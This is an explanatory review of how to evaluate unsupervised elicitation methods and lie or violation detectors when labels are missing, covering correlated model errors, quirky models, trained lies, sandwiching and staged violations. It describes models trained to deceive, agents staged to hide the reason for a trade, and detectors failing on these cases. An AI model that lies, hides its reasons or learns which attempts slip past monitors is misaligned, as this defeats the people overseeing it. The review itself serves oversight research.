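If a method answers the same question differently on different runs, some of its answers must be wrong. When two classifiers disagree on 18% of yes-no questions, one of them is wrong on each of those questions, so at least one has an error rate of 9% or more. This holds for any two classifiers.

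Comparing CCS probes with one another can reveal some failures but miss others, as experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show. When film reviews ended in "Banana" or "Shed", only some of the probes tracked the added word. A user could have noticed this split without labels, because a probe that tracks a random word agrees with one that tracks sentiment only about half the time. But when the prompt stated Alice's opinion, the probes consistently predicted her opinion instead, so comparing them would have given no warning.

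Keeping only the run with the lowest loss discards this evidence. PCA provides hardly any such evidence, because it finds essentially the same direction every time it runs on the same data.

Answers can also be stable across prompts but wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right*, analysed answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers to each question. On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For 28% of the questions, every participant who tried them got a confidently wrong answer, although only two or three people tried a typical question and a few of the official answers may be mistaken.

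A small follow-up on 48 questions found the same problem in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

Ding also shuffled the order of the answer options. GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in content on only 56% of the questions, so part of its apparent certainty came from the position of the options. Sampling more answers without shuffling the options would not have revealed this.

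Changing part of the input generally shows whether a method relies on that part. Rewording an instruction doesn't change the political leaning of the claims, so a fact-checker that relies on leaning can pass the test. To catch it, the user would have to suspect that it relies on leaning and find a way to vary leaning separately from truth.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If several classifiers make independent errors, we can calculate how accurate they are from how often they agree. Take two classifiers on a task where half the statements are true, and suppose each is equally accurate on true and false statements. Their accuracies are p₁ and p₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is:

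a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This can be rearranged as:

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

One equation isn't enough to find two accuracies. A third classifier adds one more unknown but two more equations, so we can solve for all three:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Here a₁₂ is the agreement between classifiers 1 and 2, and so on. If every pair agrees 82% of the time, each bracket on the right is 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. Either all three classifiers are 90% accurate, or all three are 10% accurate. We can't tell which from their agreement, because it stays the same if every classifier reverses all its answers. To choose between the two, we have to assume that most of the classifiers are better than guessing.

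*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) extends this idea to larger groups of classifiers and, under other assumptions, to classifiers whose errors are not independent. On two real datasets, its estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy.

### Three fact-checkers that follow politics

Now suppose three fact-checkers judge each claim by its political leaning. Each identifies the leaning correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes about leaning are independent. Claims from one side are true slightly more often, so leaning matches truth 55% of the time.

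Every pair still agrees on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of claims, and the formula still gives an accuracy of 90%. But a fact-checker is right about truth only if it detects leaning correctly on a claim where leaning matches truth, or makes a mistake about leaning on one where it doesn't:

0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 54%

The formula has correctly measured how well the fact-checkers detect politics. Nothing in their answers shows that politics is the wrong property, and adding more claims would not change the estimate. The example is invented, but Canavan and colleagues found that most methods followed political leaning when the question was about facts. The consensus-weighted ensembles they tested also rely on agreement, so they could make the same mistake.

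A smaller overlap in errors can also distort the estimate. If the classifiers all have the same accuracy p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they agree at a rate of:

a = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

The table shows what happens if a user applies the three-classifier formula anyway.

| Error correlation | Agreement at 80% real accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Agreement at 60% real accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
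|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 80% | 52% | 60% |
| 0.28 | 77% | 87% | 65% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 93% | 81% | 89% |

The estimate is most misleading for the weaker classifiers, which users most need to catch. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.28 on false claims for one type of probe, so that value is realistic. In the politics example, the correlation is about 0.64.

### Can we check that errors are independent?

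With four or more classifiers, independence makes a prediction that a user can test without labels:

(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₃₄ − 1) = (2a₁₃ − 1)(2a₂₄ − 1)

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 follow politics, 3 and 4 follow truth, and each detects its own property with 90% accuracy. Classifiers in the same pair agree 82% of the time, but classifiers from different pairs agree only 53% of the time. The left side is then about 0.41 and the right side about 0.004, so the user learns that the errors are not independent, but not which pair to trust.

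If all four follow politics, however, both sides are 0.41 and the test detects no problem. The test can therefore disprove the assumption but can't confirm it. The method in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) is based on the same multiplicative pattern and has the same weakness. Its estimates provably converge to the true accuracies if the classifiers' errors are independent.

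Another approach compares groups of cases. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) adapts the Hui–Walter method from epidemiology, which estimates the error rates of medical tests when no test is known to be right. In its simplest form, doctors give two tests to two populations with different rates of disease. The six unknowns are each test's error rates on sick and healthy people and the rate of disease in each population. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, so there are six equations.

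This removes the need for balanced data or for equal accuracy on both kinds of case. But it assumes that the tests make independent errors and have the same error rates in both populations, and these assumptions can't be checked from the data because the method uses all six equations to solve for six unknowns. If two fact-checkers judged claims by their politics, and were applied to one mostly left-wing and one mostly right-wing collection, they would fit the method perfectly, but its estimates would measure how well they detect politics.

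A user can instead try to choose predictors whose errors are plausibly independent. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that errors may be nearly independent if the predictions come from advisers who have not communicated, or from algorithms with different designs or separate sources of information. But probes that read the same activations share a source of information, and different language models learn from much of the same text.

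With labels, none of this would matter, because we could count each classifier's errors separately. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) points out that falsely assuming independence distorts accuracy estimates in a way unique to unlabelled data.

### How often do models share errors?

CCS and PCA use very different criteria, but a user can't treat their agreement as independent confirmation. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods' answers across three datasets and three models. In every case, the methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Farquhar and colleagues took this as a sign that the consistency condition in CCS contributes little.

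Using different language models to detect errors is of limited help, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although there was no publicly stated connection between them.

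Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company and size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, models will get fewer questions wrong, but checking whether they agree will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

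Later studies found similar overlaps in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *JuryProbe* (2026) tested panels of models that judged factual claims without a reference answer. In its two main sets of claims, the panels agreed to accept corrupted claims about 3 and 18 times as often as they would have if the models' errors were independent.

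*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation does not come from shared mistakes, because even ideal forecasters are all wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Errors in an answer key can similarly inflate error correlations on multiple-choice tests, because models that correctly reject the official answer appear to share an error.

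Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors in the answers and activations of 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Reading activations with trained probes reduced the share of false claims that two models both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The share fell because the probes were more accurate, though their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

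They also tested whether a classic estimator that assumes independent errors could set an upper limit on how often two models would accept the same false claim. On film reviews, the real rate exceeded this limit for about two thirds of the model pairs. The limit failed less often on the other datasets.

Agreement can be much more useful when there are many possible answers. Two models that make unrelated mistakes on an open-ended mathematics problem will rarely reach the same wrong number. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that a consensus of several models can identify correct solutions better than models trained to score each reasoning step, and that the result depends on how much the models' errors overlap. But on true-or-false tasks, which are common in unsupervised elicitation, two wrong answers to the same question are always identical.

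### Contradictions

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, whether or not errors are independent. For example, if a classifier puts an animal in two mutually exclusive categories, it must have made a mistake. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) combined contradictions with agreement to estimate accuracy. Their estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy on four datasets, but the method still treated agreement as a sign of correctness.

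Gorbett and colleagues used contradictions to find a minimum rate of shared error. They gave two models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. If both reject the true statement and accept the false one, they also share an error, but their answers look the same as confident, correct ones.

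Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true statement. A user without labels can be sure of those 6 shared errors but can't detect the other 4. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no analysis of the same unlabelled answers can raise this minimum of 6 without further assumptions. Swapping which statement in a pair is true would turn a correct shared answer into a shared error without changing the answers.

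Checking for contradictions catches a smaller share of errors when training has made the answers consistent. On questions about short passages, Gorbett and colleagues trained one set of probes on both statements in each pair and another on only one. Contradictions revealed 20% of the errors shared by probes trained on one statement, but only 5% for those trained on both. With another type of probe, the figures were 62% and 37%. CCS trains its probes to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and ICM repairs contradictions as it labels, so both leave fewer contradictions for a user to find, even when the labels are wrong.

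## Which tests can stand in for the missing labels, and how far can they be trusted?

A fact-checker that consistently sorts claims by politics can pass checks that use no labels. To catch it, researchers need cases with known answers from outside the task. The table lists five substitutes. Failing one of them is a good reason to doubt a method. Passing is informative only if the assumption in the last column holds, which nobody can fully check.

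| Substitute | How researchers know the answers | What they assume about the real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Easy labelled examples | People can answer them | Extra difficulty does not change what the method tracks |
| Models with planted knowledge | The researchers trained it in | Models that deceive on their own have similar activations |
| Sandwiching | Experts can answer, but the participants cannot | What works where non-experts fail also works where experts fail |
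| Staged violations | The researchers arranged them | Real violations are of the same kinds |
| Stress tests | The researchers added a difficulty to labelled data | Real use has no other serious difficulty |

### From easy questions to hard ones

Early evidence on easy labels was encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models on hard questions after giving them easy labelled examples, hard labelled examples or none. They then calculated how much of the possible gain the easy examples had achieved:

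gap closed = (accuracy with easy − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard − accuracy with none)

With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the result was usually 70–100% on four datasets. One was GSM8K, where easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones took six to eleven. Prompts with at most ten examples were enough to achieve this, so Hase and colleagues concluded that the examples drew out knowledge the model already had.

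The benefit shrank when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, examples from eighth-grade science closed 74% of the gap, and examples from third grade closed 57%.

A later study, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), found much weaker results. It used the answers of thousands of models to rank questions by how hard they are for models, divided each of six datasets into ten levels, then fine-tuned a model on one level and tested it on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels, and at distant levels it sometimes left the model worse than before training. On GSM8K, Qwen models improved moderately across levels, but Llama models mostly did not.

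Kordi and colleagues also found that how hard a problem is for people is only loosely related to how hard it is for models. The number of steps in a GSM8K problem correlated at 0.49 with its difficulty for models, one of the strongest correlations they found. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the correlation was −0.08. A "hard" set chosen by people may therefore contain many questions that are easy for a model, which could have made the earlier results look too good.

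The disagreement may also come from differences between the models. Hase and colleagues mainly used a pretrained model, which gains a lot from seeing what the task is, while Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions. The training method may matter too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on problems about small graphs and tested them on larger ones. Every method helped on the larger graphs except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used.

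The choice of easy task matters for probes. The blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes about 1,500 probes trained on 18 datasets with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. It compares each probe's accuracy on a new dataset with the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on that dataset. Among probes on middle and later layers, 36% reached more than 80% of the best probe's accuracy. This is a fairly low bar, because if the best probe is 95% accurate, 80% of that is only 76%.

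Sets of very simple statements, including number comparisons, were generally worse training data than ordinary question-and-answer tasks. Canavan and colleagues trained their easy-to-hard probe on number comparisons, so a different easy task might have worked better. They tried adding more sets of simple statements, but early tests on GSM8K gave similar results.

All these studies needed labels for the hard questions to measure success. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that people can almost never answer reliably, however much effort they put in, such as unsolved scientific problems. A developer could train a model on the easiest questions and measure how fast its accuracy falls at each harder level that people can still label. But accuracy might not follow the same trend beyond those levels.

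### Models that know the answer but give another

Easy questions do not test what happens when a model knows the answer and says something else. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created this situation by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model should call "120 + 45 = 265" true for Bob and false for Alice. They made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight pretrained models and 12 datasets.

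On Alice's prompts, the model gives the correct answer, so a probe trained there could learn to track either correctness or the model's output. The two differ on Bob's prompts, where a probe that tracks correctness will reject 265 and one that tracks the model's output will accept it.

Most probes on the middle layers tracked correctness. The best method, which used true labels, closed 89% of the AUROC gap between Bob's prompts and Alice's. A harder test applied the probe, trained only on Alice's easiest questions, to Bob's hardest. It reached an AUROC of 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between a probe trained to predict Bob's answers (0.53) and one trained with true labels on Alice's prompts (0.87).

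The unsupervised probes did worse. CCS and PCA each closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. Training them on all the questions, including the hard ones they would be tested on, reduced the figures to 15% for CCS and 36% for PCA, even though being able to do this without labels should have been their main advantage.

Prompt wording also mattered. On one model, CCS closed 67% of the gap when every prompt had the same format, but none of it when the formats varied. Ending each of the varied prompts with the same question about factual correctness raised the figure to 52%.

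Mallen and colleagues also looked for unusual activations. They recorded probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and measured how far new cases fell from it. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without using any examples from Bob. But the switch from Alice to Bob was the only systematic difference between the two groups. A real AI agent's activations may also change with a new customer or kind of document, and such a detector could flag those cases too.

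### Does the model believe what it denies?

A model trained to say something false may not be lying. If developers train it to say that the sky is green, it may still believe that the sky is blue, may now believe that it is green, or may have learned the answer as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something. For most families, it found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A lie detector may therefore fail on such a model because the model isn't lying.

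Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute therefore trained 13 new models and checked their beliefs. One learned to treat the user as a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model used feminine word endings. In new situations of this kind, models built on one base model acted on the trained gender 60% of the time, and those built on a newer one did so 78% of the time.

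They then compared detectors on these trained lies and on lies that models were prompted to tell. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of honest answers the detector leaves unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
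| Classifier using its replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop comes from the cut-off. The first probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers. Cooney and colleagues had set its cut-off to flag 1% of answers from an unrelated dataset, and this cut-off worked badly on the new models. A user without labels would have to set a cut-off in much the same way.

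The detectors' accuracy also depends on the type of lie. When a prompt told ordinary models to hide the user's gender, the first and third detectors already performed close to chance. Only the "did you lie?" probe detected these prompted lies well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the training probably caused its drop in accuracy on the trained models.

Another language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained lies. This figure is inflated because the researchers had kept only the lies that the reasoning revealed. They acknowledge that their method is circular, since proving that a model believes something it denies requires some way to detect the lie, and the test therefore cannot include lies they have no way to detect. They also did not train any models to evade the detectors.

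Even with good labels, a mistake in the analysis can inflate a result. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and others reported that their probe had a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues corrected how the code set the cut-off, recall was 73.2%.

### Sandwiching: experts hold the key

A sandwiching experiment uses a model that knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model, and the experts judge the results. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, the non-experts want a piece of software but cannot fully describe it or check the result. The model writes a requirements document, and an expert evaluation measures how closely the document matches what the non-experts wanted.

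To test unsupervised elicitation this way, a developer would run the method without the experts' labels and then have the experts mark its answers. The author-gender task used to test ICM was similar, with the bloggers themselves as the experts.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind with exam questions and questions about long passages. People who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did without help.

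Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, and the model's own answer was right on exactly three of them. People were 55% accurate before talking to the model and 71% accurate afterwards. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer.

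Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier data and found that, on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to be right. This may be partly because people talked longer about harder questions. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model.

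That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone catching a mistake. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of questions of every kind. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they get 79% right. The advantage over the model disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. Sandwiching results should therefore include a comparison with accepting the model's answer.

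A good result shows that a method works where non-experts fail, as long as experts can judge the answers. If all the experts share a misconception, they will reward a method that repeats it. Questions that experts can answer may also be easier for a model, because people have written about them.

Sometimes no expert knows the whole answer, but a specialist can rule out one option. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) studies such partial labels. Suppose each question has four options and the specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A method that is wrong 30% of the time will pick the ruled-out option on 10% of questions, so we can triple that 10% to recover the error rate of 30%, which means an accuracy of 70%.

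Partial labels that rule out one option do not help with true-or-false questions, where ruling out one option gives the full answer. According to the paper, they may also be hard to define for open-ended problems. If people can no longer give feedback and it is unclear what counts as correct, neither partial nor ordinary labels are reliable.

### How many staged violations are enough?

A company could also test a detector on violations it has staged. In the share-sale example, it could instruct an agent to sell because of the supplier's confidential message and then hide the reason. The company would know the label because it gave the instruction.

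Suppose the detector catches all 59 staged violations. If its true recall were 95%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and with a lower recall it would be smaller. The result therefore supports a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence. The table shows how many violations the company needs to stage for other recall targets at the same confidence level, depending on how many the detector misses.

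| Recall to support | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These numbers are small enough to be practical, but they hold only if the test cases are independent random draws from the violations the detector will face. Fifty-nine versions of one script, with different company names, could be little better than a single case.

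The kinds of violation staged matter even more. Nobody knows what share of real violations the staged cases represent. If it is only 40%, catching all 59 supports a recall of at least 95% on that 40%, but the detector might miss everything else, so its overall recall could be as low as 38%.

Real cases labelled by experts would avoid this problem if experts could recognise the violations after a long investigation. But at 20 violations per million actions, they would have to investigate about three million random actions to find 59. Searching where violations seem likely would take less work, but it would mostly find the kinds people already expect.

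Violations that a model is instructed to commit may also differ from spontaneous ones. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors that worked on prompted lies did much worse on lies that models had been trained to tell, so the difference could matter a lot. Those trained models may themselves differ from a model that starts to deceive without anyone intending it.

Staged cases can also look artificial to the model being tested. Smith and colleagues asked Google models whether they would expect prompts from MASK, an honesty test, in real use. One of these prompts casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House. Most of the models found the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The question itself may have made the models suspicious, so this does not show that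 they would notice artificial prompts without being asked.

The labels can be wrong too. In another test that Smith and colleagues examined, a user says that the right answer to a biology question will help them build a weapon. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong answer, followed by an explanation to the user that the answer was meant to disrupt the plan. A simple scoring rule would label this as deception despite the explanation.

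### Do stress tests measure progress or invite patches?

Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that contain the main difficulties of the methods' most important uses. The case for this is strong because a method that follows a professor's opinion on school arithmetic could easily follow popular opinion on a question nobody can check, and it is better to discover this weakness while labels exist.

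One objection is that developers will patch their methods until they pass. A reader commenting on the earlier post by Shrivastava and colleagues, which had called for harder datasets, worried about a "minimum viable fix". If 3,000 training examples do not solve a problem, a developer might use 30,000, with a tenth of them about not exploiting human weaknesses, and solve 90% of the problem on the latest benchmark without fixing the underlying fault.

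Fabien Roger replied that he would welcome a simple fix if it worked robustly. He would be "pretty excited" about a technique that solved 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, as long as it did not seem to exploit a difference between the benchmark and reality. The technique would also have to be used where solving 90% of the problem helps.

Tests built by someone other than the developer reduce the role of luck and tuning. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a method, none of which works in real use, and each has a 10% chance of passing the developer's own test. The chance that at least one passes is 65%. If someone else then builds a new test with the same pass rate, the version that passed the first test has only a 10% chance of passing the new one. The new test has to stay hidden until the developer has finalized the method.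 Canavan and colleagues have published their datasets, which helps other researchers but also lets developers tune methods to them.

Roger's condition about exploiting the benchmark is harder to check. Different teams may simplify in the same way, for instance by using school mathematics because the answers are easy to verify. A method could then pass every team's test for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere. Researchers can look for such shortcuts by changing one feature of the data at a time, but they will only test the features they suspect.

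How far a test can be trusted depends on what it is used for. A test that catches 90% of careless errors in a large set of research notes would be very useful. If it caught the same share of attempts to release a pathogen, the 10% it missed could still cause a disaster, especially if an AI system can find out which attempts get through.

Even a good set of tests can miss a difficulty that nobody foresaw, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge about their own tests. Stress tests are therefore most reliable for rejecting methods. A method that passes several independent tests deserves more trust in similar conditions, but passing them does not measure its recall on cases without labels.

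### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should list every use of true labels, whether to choose settings, such as a probe's layer and cut-off, or to prepare the data. According to a footnote added to *How well do truth probes generalise?* after a reader's question, even its "unsupervised" methods used labels to choose each probe's direction and, in some datasets, to keep one true and one false answer per question. An evaluation should also list how many versions the researchers scored before choosing one.

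An evaluation should include baselines that show what the method adds. Canavan and colleagues' stress tests are a good example, as they include untrained probes, simple prompts and comparisons with true labels. If people make the final decision, the evaluation should also report the score those people would get by accepting the model's answer every time.

For the conditions tested, readers need to know where the cases came from, who built them, how the researchers established the labels and how common each label was. A detector's recall should come with its false-alarm rate and the data used to set the cut-off. The untested conditions should be just as specific. An invented report on the share-sale detector might contain these entries:

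| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Labels used | 200 staged sales, to choose the layer, the direction and the best of 12 versions |
| Cut-off | Set to flag 0.1% of last year's ordinary trades |
| Baselines | Untrained probe caught 21 of 59 new staged sales; a zero-shot prompt caught 34 |
| Result | Caught 59 of 59, staged by an outside team after the developer had fixed the method |
| Conditions tested | One model, instructed to trade on a confidential message and hide the reason |
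| Conditions untested | Uninstructed violations, other kinds of violation, newer models, agents trained against the detector |

These entries show that the 95% recall figure applies to instructed sales by one model. If the company replaces that model, it should repeat the test before relying on the figure again. The list of untested conditions can include only those somebody has thought of, so a condition that isn't listed shouldn't be assumed safe.
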